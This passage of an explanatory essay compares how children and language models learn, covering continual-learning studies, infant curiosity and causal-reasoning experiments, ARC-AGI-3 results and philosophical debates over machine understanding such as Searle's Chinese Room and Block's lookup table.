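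They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. The results are little evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform, but they show that finding a structure inside a model is weak evidence that the model can use it.

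### Continual learning at the end of 2026

Continual learning means updating a model's weights with new material without making it forget what it learned before. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, is the best-established method. Hou and colleagues cite work in which a small share of the original text was enough to let models of up to 10 billion weights absorb new material with almost no loss. Replay needs the old data, which people who adapt somebody else's model often don't have. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or reserve separate parts of the network for each task.

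Adding single facts to a trained model remains hard. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. Afterwards, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts if the training had repeated each fact in the same words, compared with 46% if it had used 24 varied examples per fact.

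In a further experiment, how well the model remembered a fact depended on how later facts were taught. After training on ten more facts, the model correctly answered 44–48% of questions about the earlier fact if the later training was varied and 8–9% if it was repetitive, regardless of how it had been taught the earlier fact.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The teacher was a copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student was trained to give similar answers without seeing the fact. This is about as close as current methods come to the transfer of memories from hippocampus to neocortex. But the student answered only 13–31% of questions about earlier facts correctly, depending on the version, and direct training on varied examples did better.

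Some apparent forgetting is a failure to retrieve information that is still there. When O'Neill's model failed every question about a fact after repetitive training, it typically still retained 69% of the training's gain in the log-probability of the fact's wording. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, taught mostly small models a series of classification tasks, then retrained only the output layer, which turns activations into tokens. For models that had learned with replay or distillation, this closed 96–99% of the gap to models trained on all the tasks together. For models that had used neither, it closed about three quarters of the gap. Retraining the output layer does not cure forgetting, because the researchers could retune it for each old task before testing.

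*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) also traces much of the damage to the output layer, specifically to the weights for tokens that are rare in the new text. A small change to the training procedure prevented 39–68% of the forgetting in models of 160 million to 12 billion weights. Editing the weights for those rare tokens after training reversed less than 5% of it. Kim's much larger recovery probably came from having examples of the old tasks to retrain on.

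Richard Sutton, whose work with Andrew Barto led to temporal difference learning, is more optimistic. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm, which keeps resetting a small fraction of a network's least useful units. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. The main published tests of the algorithm, from 2024, concerned a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new during long training.

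The largest models mostly rely on text outside the weights, and Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much they gain from experience this way. In one of its six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the format changes. The score compares a system that has its earlier experience with the same system starting afresh each time:

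gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, 25.4%, with the full record of its earlier work in its context. Systems built to select and organise memories generally did no better, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. Common failures included keeping an early wrong belief despite feedback and generalising too much from the latest case.

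Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights, so every system they ranked relied on rereading a record of what had happened. Stronger models have come out since, and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several newer tests, including one in which systems forecast world events as the news arrives.

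## Choosing what to learn and learning from other people

Developers choose what a language model reads in training. Asawa and colleagues also chose the questions and their order in their tests of learning from experience. A baby doesn't choose where her parents take her, but she decides where to look, what to grab and what to drop, and these choices affect what she learns.

In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson of Johns Hopkins University published an experiment with 11-month-olds. The babies watched a ball roll towards a wall and disappear behind a screen. When the screen went up, the ball was either resting against the wall or, thanks to a trick, on the far side of it. The researchers then showed the babies that the ball squeaked. Babies who had seen the impossible event connected the squeak with the ball, while those who had seen the ordinary event showed no sign of learning this. The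 impossible event did not help babies learn about a different toy, so it had not simply made them more alert.

The babies also played differently afterwards. Those who had seen a toy pass through a wall tended to bang it on the table, while those who had seen a toy hover in the air tended to drop it. In a later study by Jasmin Perez and Feigenson, babies lost their special interest in the toy once they saw that the wall had a hole in it. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that psychologists still disagree about whether babies look longer at impossible events only because the picture is unusual. This objection is weaker for these results, because an unusual picture doesn't explain why babies bang one toy and drop another.

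Surprise alone would be a poor guide, though. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that a child who attended only to the most surprising things could get stuck on random ones, such as the pattern of raindrops, which nobody can learn to predict. Babies seem to avoid this. Celeste Kidd and colleagues found in 2012 that seven- and eight-month-olds looked away soonest from events with very low or very high surprisal. One explanation is that learners prefer things they are getting better at predicting. If a baby's average surprisal for a new toy fell from 8 bits to 4 while the raindrops stayed at 8, she would prefer the toy even though the raindrops were now more surprising.

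### Which blocks set off the machine

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues use a box called a blicket detector to study how children work out causes. The box lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called "blickets", are on top.

In a 2001 experiment, block A set off a machine by itself and block B did not. The machine then lit up both times the experimenter put the two blocks on it together. It had now lit up two of the three times B was on it, but three- and four-year-olds mostly said that B was not a "blicket", a block that sets off the machine. Other children saw B by itself fail once and work twice, the same two times out of three, and mostly said that it was a blicket. So the children took into account that A could explain the light, rather than just counting how often a block and the light went together.

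Children also run the tests themselves. Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz (2011) gave preschoolers two beads stuck together, which set off a similar machine. If the children had learned that only some beads worked, about half of them pulled the pair apart and tried each bead separately. If every earlier bead had worked, hardly any did.

In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a text version of the task and let them choose which objects to put on the machine. The models did well when any one blicket could set it off, but struggled when it needed two at once. Adults have the same bias toward single-block rules, and an earlier study found that preschoolers were better than adults at discovering the two-block rule. The models may have picked up the bias from text that adults wrote. It shrank when the researchers made the models list many possible rules and cross out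 those the evidence contradicted. The models were older than those now in use, but the result suggests that they could reason about the evidence better than they collected it.

### Trial and error in machines

Reinforcement learning is a form of trial and error for machines. The system, usually called an agent, acts, receives a reward and adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely.

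Suppose a language model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program checks them and gives a reward of 1 to the two that are correct and 0 to the rest. The average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training makes each correct solution more likely, with a push proportional to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with a push proportional to 0.25. As in the dopamine formula, the expected reward is subtracted from the actual reward. If the solutions are all wrong or all correct, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the problems must be neither too hard nor too easy. Developers usually choose the problems for a model, whereas a child often finds her own.

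Researchers have tried to build in curiosity by rewarding an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put such an agent in a maze and added a television that showed random pictures when the agent changed the channel. The television greatly slowed its progress, because changing the channel always produced another picture it couldn't predict. Unlike this agent, babies apparently have some protection against getting stuck watching random events such as falling raindrops.

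### Who is better at chess

People also do more than models with the lessons they are given. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught people and models a made-up ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill: Einstein, Elvis Presley, and the presidents Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy.

The learners saw only sentences about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order, and answered "true" or "false". One person might learn that "Lincoln is better than Einstein" is true and that "Lincoln is worse than Einstein" is false. After 20 rounds with feedback, they took a test on every pair in both orders, including reversals ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln") and comparisons between people further apart in the ranking.

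Three open models, each with about 70 billion weights, learned either through fine-tuning, which changed their weights by further training on a small set of examples, or in context, with the earlier sentences and answers kept in their input. Models learning in context got over 90% of the training sentences right within two rounds, while people took about ten rounds and fine-tuned models took 35.

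The fine-tuned models eventually answered every training sentence correctly, but they did no better than guessing on reversals. They scored 79% overall on the test when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and 73% when it put Presley above Einstein. People scored 90% and 86%. Models learning in context did better than fine-tuned models but worse than people.

Of the 54 people in the analysis, 37 said they had the whole ranking in mind during the test, although nobody had told them to make one. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. When Han and McClelland gave one of the models the ranking as a single line of text, it answered almost perfectly. They conclude that the models could use a good summary but did not make one for themselves.

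The comparison somewhat favors people, because Han and McClelland excluded 18 of their 72 participants for not learning the training sentences well enough, while every model run passed. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the failure on reversals shows that a network can store a sentence perfectly in its weights through fine-tuning without being able to use what the sentence implies.

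### Pointing, watching and being taught

Children learn much of what they know from other people, which takes some skill. In Dare Baldwin's experiments in the early 1990s, an adult named a toy inside a bucket while a toddler was looking at a different toy. Children of about 18 months looked up, checked where the adult was looking and connected the word with the toy in the bucket. Psychologists call this joint attention. A learner who only connected each word with whatever was in view would have got the wrong toy. Vong's network, which matched words to pictures from a child's head camera, had no way to use joint attention.

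Children can influence what they learn by pointing. Katarina Begus and colleagues found in 2014 that 16-month-olds were better at copying an adult's action with an object if they had pointed at that object first. Babies can also learn from an adult's facial expression. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, an experimenter drew a ball from a box of red and white balls and looked at it before the baby could see it. Babies normally look longer at an unlikely colour. When the experimenter had looked surprised, this pattern disappeared or reversed, as if the babies already expected something unlikely. Some of the effects were small and depended on the order of the trials.

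Teaching can also limit what children discover. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) showed preschoolers a toy with several functions. Children who were deliberately taught one function by an adult played with little else and discovered fewer of the others than children who had seen the adult trigger it by accident. The taught children reasonably inferred that there was little else to find, because a helpful teacher who knew of more functions would probably have shown them.

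In 2025, Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues published a framework for language acquisition centred on this kind of learning in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In their constructivist account, children build up their language gradually and actively from what they hear, see and do with other people. The framework explains the data gap between children and models by how children learn rather than how much they hear. In Corporaal's *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI*, Rowland says that AI researchers "could learn a lot from babies".

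The framework is a guide for building theories, so it doesn't estimate how many fewer words children need because they learn this way. Direct conversation with adults may reduce the number they need by less than one would think. Marisa Casillas and colleagues (2020) recorded young children in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico, where adults spoke directly to them for less than four minutes an hour. The children still reached early milestones in speech at about the usual ages. They could, however, watch and listen to other people's conversations, which a text-only model cannot do.

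*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) tested one kind of social feedback on a language model. It points out that ordinary pretraining corrects a model after every token, while a child mostly finds out whether she has been understood. The researchers therefore rewarded one model when a second model could answer a question using what the first had written. This changed how the first model wrote but did not improve its scores on language tests.

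In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and a computer model learned video games either alone or with written advice from an earlier player. Advice written by the model helped both people and the model learn faster. The model learned better from machine advice than from human advice, because people often described complicated rules vaguely or left out important ones. For people, the difference between machine and human advice was too small to be reliable.

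A learner can also ask for missing information. ProactiveBench, a test described by the technology news site The Decoder, gave 22 models pictures with something missing, such as an object hidden behind another. To pass, a model had to request what it needed, such as a different camera angle. Larger models did not ask better questions.

### Passing on and finding out

Gopnik draws on this research in a 2023 article with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, which distinguishes transmission, or passing on what other people know, from the search for truth, which tests ideas against the world. Children do both, but she argues that a language model is a tool for transmission, like writing or a library. Pretraining rewards the model for matching its training text, including any common mistakes. It doesn't involve testing ideas by experiment, as a child does by pulling two beads apart.

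The article's evidence includes a task in which the learner has to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Most people associate the ruler with the compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot. Most of the language models tested did much worse, though GPT-4 came fairly close to the children.

The case against Gopnik's view is much stronger than it was in 2023. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis cannot have been simple transmission, because nobody had a proof to transmit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports solutions to two open problems in black hole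 physics, as well as three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch.

Gopnik's account of pretraining still seems right, but it fits reinforcement learning badly, because a checker that accepts only correct answers rewards the model for being right even where most of the text is wrong. She could reply that a proof needs no contact with the world, but a circuit does not work just because it agrees with existing text. Her distinction therefore holds between two kinds of training signal and no longer separates children from machines.

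### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is more like the blicket detector than a mathematics problem is. Earlier ARC tests used static puzzles. In this one, the player gets a game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a few possible actions, but no rules or stated goal. The player has to act, watch what changes and work out what counts as winning.

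People solved all 135 games without instructions, according to The Decoder, partly because the designers had revised or removed games that were too hard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes this process and reports that at least two people beat each remaining game. So "humans score 100%" means that every game is solvable, not that a typical person solves them all.

The score is based on the ratio of a typical first-time human player's action count to the player's own, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit. Thinking between moves does not lower the score.

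At the launch in March, every leading model scored below 1%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. One reason for the low scores was that the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, passes on only the notes the model chooses to keep. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6's scores tripled if the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long.

The table gives the more recent scores. The GPT-6 Astra score is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other three are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

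| Model | Standard harness | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026) credits the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The higher figures, from runs that kept the model's reasoning between moves, are arguably fairer for comparison with people. Keeping that reasoning gives the model no information about the game, and human players also remember what they were thinking from one move to the next.

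The way the models play also bears on Han and McClelland's conclusion. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules of a game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the pieces. This is much like what the people who memorised the chess ranking did, and nobody gave Astra the summary. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further by having models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what had happened so far. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from about 13% to 95% with no change to its weights. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive but said nobody yet knows how robust the ability is outside such games.

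The designers of ARC-AGI-3 still decide what counts as winning, though they don't tell the player. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) instead used a task in which learners choose their own goals. People gradually explored and learned to achieve different goals, while most of the five models either kept exploiting one solution or did poorly. Even Centaur, one of the five, made choices that differed substantially from people's, although its developers had trained it on the results of psychology experiments to behave like a person.

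## What it means to understand something

A person can win an ARC-AGI-3 game by working out the rules or by memorising a friend's winning moves. Both methods work from the same starting position, but the memorised moves may fail from a different one. Most people would say that only the player who worked out the rules understands the game. Philosophers often start from a similar idea, that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together.

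The philosopher James Woodward replaces the metaphor of "seeing" with the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?" A person who understands a bicycle knows that the pedals will spin uselessly if the chain comes off. She also knows that a coat of paint won't affect the brakes, since part of understanding a thing is knowing which changes make no difference.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts differing accounts of understanding by treating every claim as "S understands T", where S is a system and T is the target, and asking what relation "understands" stands for. The question "Do language models understand language?" leaves the system, the target and the relation unspecified. The system could be language models in general, one trained model, that model with a search engine, or the model together with the person who writes its prompts.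 The target could be grammar or the meanings of words, and a system might understand one and not the other.

### Two ways to predict a fall

Chen and colleagues compare accounts of the relation by imagining two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances. EQUATION uses Newton's physics:

distance = ½ × g × (time)²

On Earth, g is about 9.8 metres per second squared, so an object falls 4.9 metres in one second and 44.1 metres in three. The formula ignores air resistance, but the measurements in the table include its effects. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. Two scientists can agree on these scores and still disagree about which system better understands falling objects, because one thinks scoring well is at least part of what understanding is, and the other thinks the score is only evidence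 of something inside the system.

On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do. LOOK-UP wins if this one test is all that matters, but hardly anyone who holds the account would stop there. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer unless somebody measured that time. EQUATION also does better on Woodward's question. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, an object would fall about 7 metres in three seconds. Doubling the object's weight would change nothing, because weight does not appear in the formula.

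This verdict has two weak points. If g is a fixed number inside EQUATION, a person has to change it to get the answer for the Moon, so the person and the program pass Woodward's test together. EQUATION is also very inaccurate for parachutes, so a table of parachute measurements would do better there. An ability-based account has to say which questions count, and how many a system must answer correctly to be credited with a general ability.

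The same problem comes up with people. A law graduate who passes the bar exam has answered a limited set of questions, and we infer that she can handle cases the exam did not include. The inference is reasonable because we know roughly how people come to pass such exams. Chen and colleagues point out that the same inference may not hold for a language model with the same score. Poor performance can also hide an ability, as when a good student panics in an exam.

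On model-based accounts, understanding depends on whether a system contains a representation or procedure that captures how the target works. EQUATION has one, since its formula states how distance depends on time and gravity, while LOOK-UP has only pairs of numbers. EQUATION therefore understands better, even if it scores lower on a test. These accounts also explain why some understanding is deeper. For example, Newton's laws give a deeper understanding than Kepler's laws of planetary motion because one can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's.

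But a purely model-based account gives an odd result when applied to a person. Suppose scientists found that a man's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but he misapplied the law whenever he tried to use it. Few people would say he understood it. The language models that built an accurate map of a word grid but could not use it were in much the same position. Some accounts therefore require that a system both have an inner model and use it.

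EQUATION's model is also false, strictly speaking, because objects on Earth do not fall through a vacuum. Some philosophers think understanding requires accurate representations. Others reply that scientists understand a great deal using things that don't exist, such as frictionless planes. I find the second view more plausible, since a physicist who knows what her formula leaves out understands falling better than someone who has memorised the right numbers. But that knowledge is part of her understanding, and EQUATION lacks it.

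### History and experience

Some philosophers also require that a system's abilities or inner model come from the target in the right way, a condition about history that Chen and colleagues call etiology. If LOOK-UP's numbers come from real measurements, it has a direct link to falling objects, though perhaps one that supports only a narrow claim about how certain objects fell in certain places. If somebody filled the table with random numbers that happened to be right, it would have no such link. The example leaves out where EQUATION came from, so people who care about history may disagree about EQUATION simply because they imagine different origins.

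To apply the requirement to people, we can imagine a therapist who has come to understand a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that the same sessions with her would have left the therapist with exactly the same thoughts. Does the therapist understand Alex B., whom she has never met? Chen and colleagues ask the same question about an AI therapist. Anyone inclined to say no thinks that history matters to understanding. One could also answer that the therapist understands people like Alex but has not met this one.

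The other possible addition is conscious experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl has not felt it, even if she can define the word. This requirement does not help to choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, because presumably neither feels anything. It is also more plausible for some subjects than for others. It is hard to see how anyone could fully understand grief without some idea of how it feels, but understanding falling objects seems to require no such experience. Even with love, the experience may only be how people acquire the right inner model, and the understanding may be the model itself. The feeling of understanding is also an unreliable guide, as people often discover when they try to explain something they thought they understood.

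### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that computers cannot understand language. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person can infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer. Searle called the claim that such a program literally understands the story "strong AI".

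He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and identify the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the symbols he hands out are answers. Suppose the rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

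1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that would make any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program by hand without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle's argument counts against an ability-based account, because the answers are perfect, and against any model-based account on which the right program is enough. It still allows for machines that think, since Searle regarded brains as such machines. He thought that the brain's biology produces understanding, and that something made of other materials might produce it too if it had the same causal powers. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French less well than English and German less well than French, but he put his understanding of Chinese, and the computer's of anything, at zero.

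In 1984 he gave a more general version:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they handle symbols by their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents, so that thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics.
4. So a program alone is not enough for a mind.

Searle's Chinese room is supposed to establish his third premise, that form is not enough for meaning. David Chalmers replied with a parody. Recipes are formal too, and form is not enough for crumbliness, but people can still make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. A running program, unlike one on a shelf, is a physical process with effects of its own. The parody shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow if "a program" means a running program, so he has to rely on the room, where the program does run.

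According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. He also thought the reply led to absurd conclusions, such as that a stomach understands things, because a stomach can also be described as processing information.

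Searle's answer assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, which most of us could not solve ourselves. David Cole imagined asking the room "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle or express his memories or opinions. If anyone understood the questions, it would be someone else, so Searle's not understanding them is little evidence that nobody does. This seems to me a good answer to Searle, though it only shows that the room might contain understanding. Searle was right that insisting it must begs the question.

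According to the robot reply, the room lacks contact with the world. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols could come to stand for real hamburgers. Searle first noted that anyone who makes this reply gives up strong AI, because they accept that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more symbols, and some of the symbols he hands out move the arms, but he knows none of this and still understands nothing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and a hamburger, and that other links might work. In the terms Chen and colleagues use, the systems reply changes which system is in question, while the robot reply adds a requirement about the system's history.

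Searle made the same argument about a simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes arranged like the brain's nerve cells, and thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But no single nerve cell understands Chinese either. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the argument to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no glow, and concluding that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. Waving a magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see. Our sense of what a room full of paper could do may be just as unreliable, because a person working by hand would take an extremely long time to produce one convincing answer.

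Language models differ from Schank's programs in that nobody wrote their rules. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that these models make Searle's argument obsolete because they place words on a map of meaning. On a simple map with one axis for deadliness and one for speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A language model's map has thousands of dimensions. But Searle could reply that a map of how words relate to one another is still only syntax, and that he could do the calculations in his room without learning what a tiger is. The essay adds that many models can now also recognise an apple through a camera, which repeats the robot reply. The map does show that the picture of a rule book is misleading, since any book good enough to fool native speakers would have to contain something similarly rich.

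In 2010 Searle described his argument as being about consciousness, which his 1980 paper mentions only in passing. If understanding requires consciousness by definition, nobody can settle whether a machine understands until they know whether it is conscious. The 1980 argument was more ambitious, because Searle meant it to show that a program is not enough for understanding, whatever one thinks about consciousness.

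### A table of every conversation

Searle's rule book could in principle contain clever procedures, but the machine that Ned Block described a year later in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) only looks up replies. A large team of programmers first lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible, perhaps basing that side on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each later sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

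Block's imagined machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He doesn't require the process to be like ours, because he thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but thought in a very different way.

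A person could do what the machine does by memorising Chinese replies to every possible Chinese remark. On an ability-based account, this person would understand Chinese. Adding a condition on how the replies are produced would avoid this result, but the account would then no longer be purely about ability. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, tries to avoid this problem by arguing that the machine's use of language already shows that it lacks intelligence, so there is no need to look inside it.

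Block thought his argument would hold even if the table were too large to build. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He thought physics might still allow some version of the machine, but he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if it gets even an imaginary case wrong.

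Because language models are real systems, the number of possible conversations limits how they can work. Trinity Large's pretraining data came to about 12.75 trillion words, or some 640 billion sentences of 20 words. Even if no sentence appeared twice, that would cover only about one in 1,600 of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences. There are 10³⁰ ways to put two such sentences together, and the data would cover fewer than one in a billion billion of them. Almost any conversation longer than a few lines is therefore new to the model, and a look-up table would contain no reply to it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes a remark that look-up tables "only give back what has been already put in". A model that replies sensibly to new conversations must be working out its replies in some other way.

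A system that doesn't look up its answers in a giant table could still work in an unimpressive way. Block himself suggested that a small table combined with a bag of conversational tricks might do as well as most people in a typed conversation. The modern version of this idea is that a language model has an enormous number of shallow rules of thumb about which words go together. The size of a complete lookup table doesn't rule this out, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that evidence from inside networks is making it increasingly hard to believe.

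### One kind of understanding or several

In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers who work on language processing, 51% said a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% said it never could. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) cite this split in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* as evidence that the field is divided, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the field "deeply divided".

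Mitchell and Krakauer suggest there may be more than one kind of understanding. They describe human understanding as compressing a lot of experience into small models of cause and effect. For example, Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions with circles on top of circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Language models instead pick up statistical patterns on a scale no person could manage. Mitchell and Krakauer think this might count as a new form of understanding, one of several "species in a larger zoo of related concepts". It would suit problems that need huge amounts of recorded knowledge, while human understanding would suit problems with little data and clear causes.

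The division between these kinds of understanding no longer matches the division between people and machines well. When GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote down the rules of an unfamiliar game as short logical statements, which is the compressed kind of model that Mitchell and Krakauer associated with people. People also rely on the statistical kind. Native English speakers say "big red ball" and never "red big ball", but few could state the rule. These examples are consistent with the idea that there are several kinds of understanding, and may even support it, since one person or model can have more than one kind. Mitchell still thinks that AI works by non-human mechanisms, and Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she calls it a form of "alien intelligence".

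*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) goes further and questions whether a system's understanding of a subject has to be in one place. It describes an imaginary case that passes from one jury panel to the next, with only the notes on the table carrying over. The final verdict may be sound even though it doesn't reflect any single panel's understanding of the case. If language models are like this, a model that solves a problem and then explains it badly may not be faking. The test "if you can't explain it, you don't really understand it" assumes that solving and explaining draw on the same source, and the speaker who says "big red ball" shows that this can be false of people too.

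If many kinds of understanding are allowed, any success could count as one of them, including LOOK-UP's. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues ask people to say which kind they mean and what would count as evidence for it. They also suggest that the kind should depend on the purpose. Performance may be all that matters in a tool, while someone who uses an AI system to learn about chess or the mind will care about its inner model. A patient may reasonably want more than either from a therapist.

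### Understanding as taking part

Other philosophers explain meaning in terms of what people do together. They often start from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a word's meaning is, roughly, its use. One can take this to support an ability-based account, on which someone understands "bottle" if she uses the word properly in different situations. But for Wittgenstein, what counts as proper use depends on a shared practice.

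Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models do not take part in the practice of making claims and being held responsible for them. When a friend tells you that the train leaves at six, she takes on a commitment. You can ask how she knows, and if the train left at five, you can blame her and trust her less next time. A model can produce the same sentence, but Fenoglio holds that only people judge whether it is correct and bear responsibility for relying on it. More capable models would not change this, because others give you a place in the practice, and no test of ability can detect it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a place.

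This account explains responsibility better than it explains understanding. A three-year-old knows what "teeth" means well before her parents hold her to the claim that she has brushed them. Fenoglio could reply that the child is already being drawn into the practice, since her parents correct her and expect her to learn. That is true, but people also correct language models in post-training, and it is not obvious why only the child's correction should count.

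In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) start from the idea that words need the right intentions behind them to have literal meaning. Scrabble tiles that fall out of the box and happen to spell "dog" are not about dogs, because nobody meant anything by them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions, and that the meanings the words have among human speakers cannot make up for this. They accept that people can still gain knowledge from what a model writes.

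Their argument depends on what it takes to have an intention. Someone with an ability-based account could say that a system has an intention if it pursues a goal over many steps and changes its plan when something goes wrong, which current models do. Someone who thinks intentions require consciousness, or a life in which things matter, will say that these models only appear to have them. The disagreement about understanding then becomes a disagreement about intention, with much the same accounts on offer.

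## Testing understanding by performance

An ability-based account suggests testing understanding by setting problems and marking the answers, but correct answers can come from a different ability than the one being tested. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans did very well at sums, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was right about 89% of the time when the questioner knew the answer, but only about 6% when the questioner did not. People's posture changed slightly as Hans reached the right number, and he had learned to stop tapping when he saw the change. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed in August 2026, uses the horse as a warning to people who test AI.

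Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is the ability the test is designed to measure. Millière and Buckner describe performance as at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that later findings can overturn it. A language model may score well because the questions leaked into its training text. It may also score well by using a shallow cue, for example if the longest option in a multiple-choice exam is usually correct.

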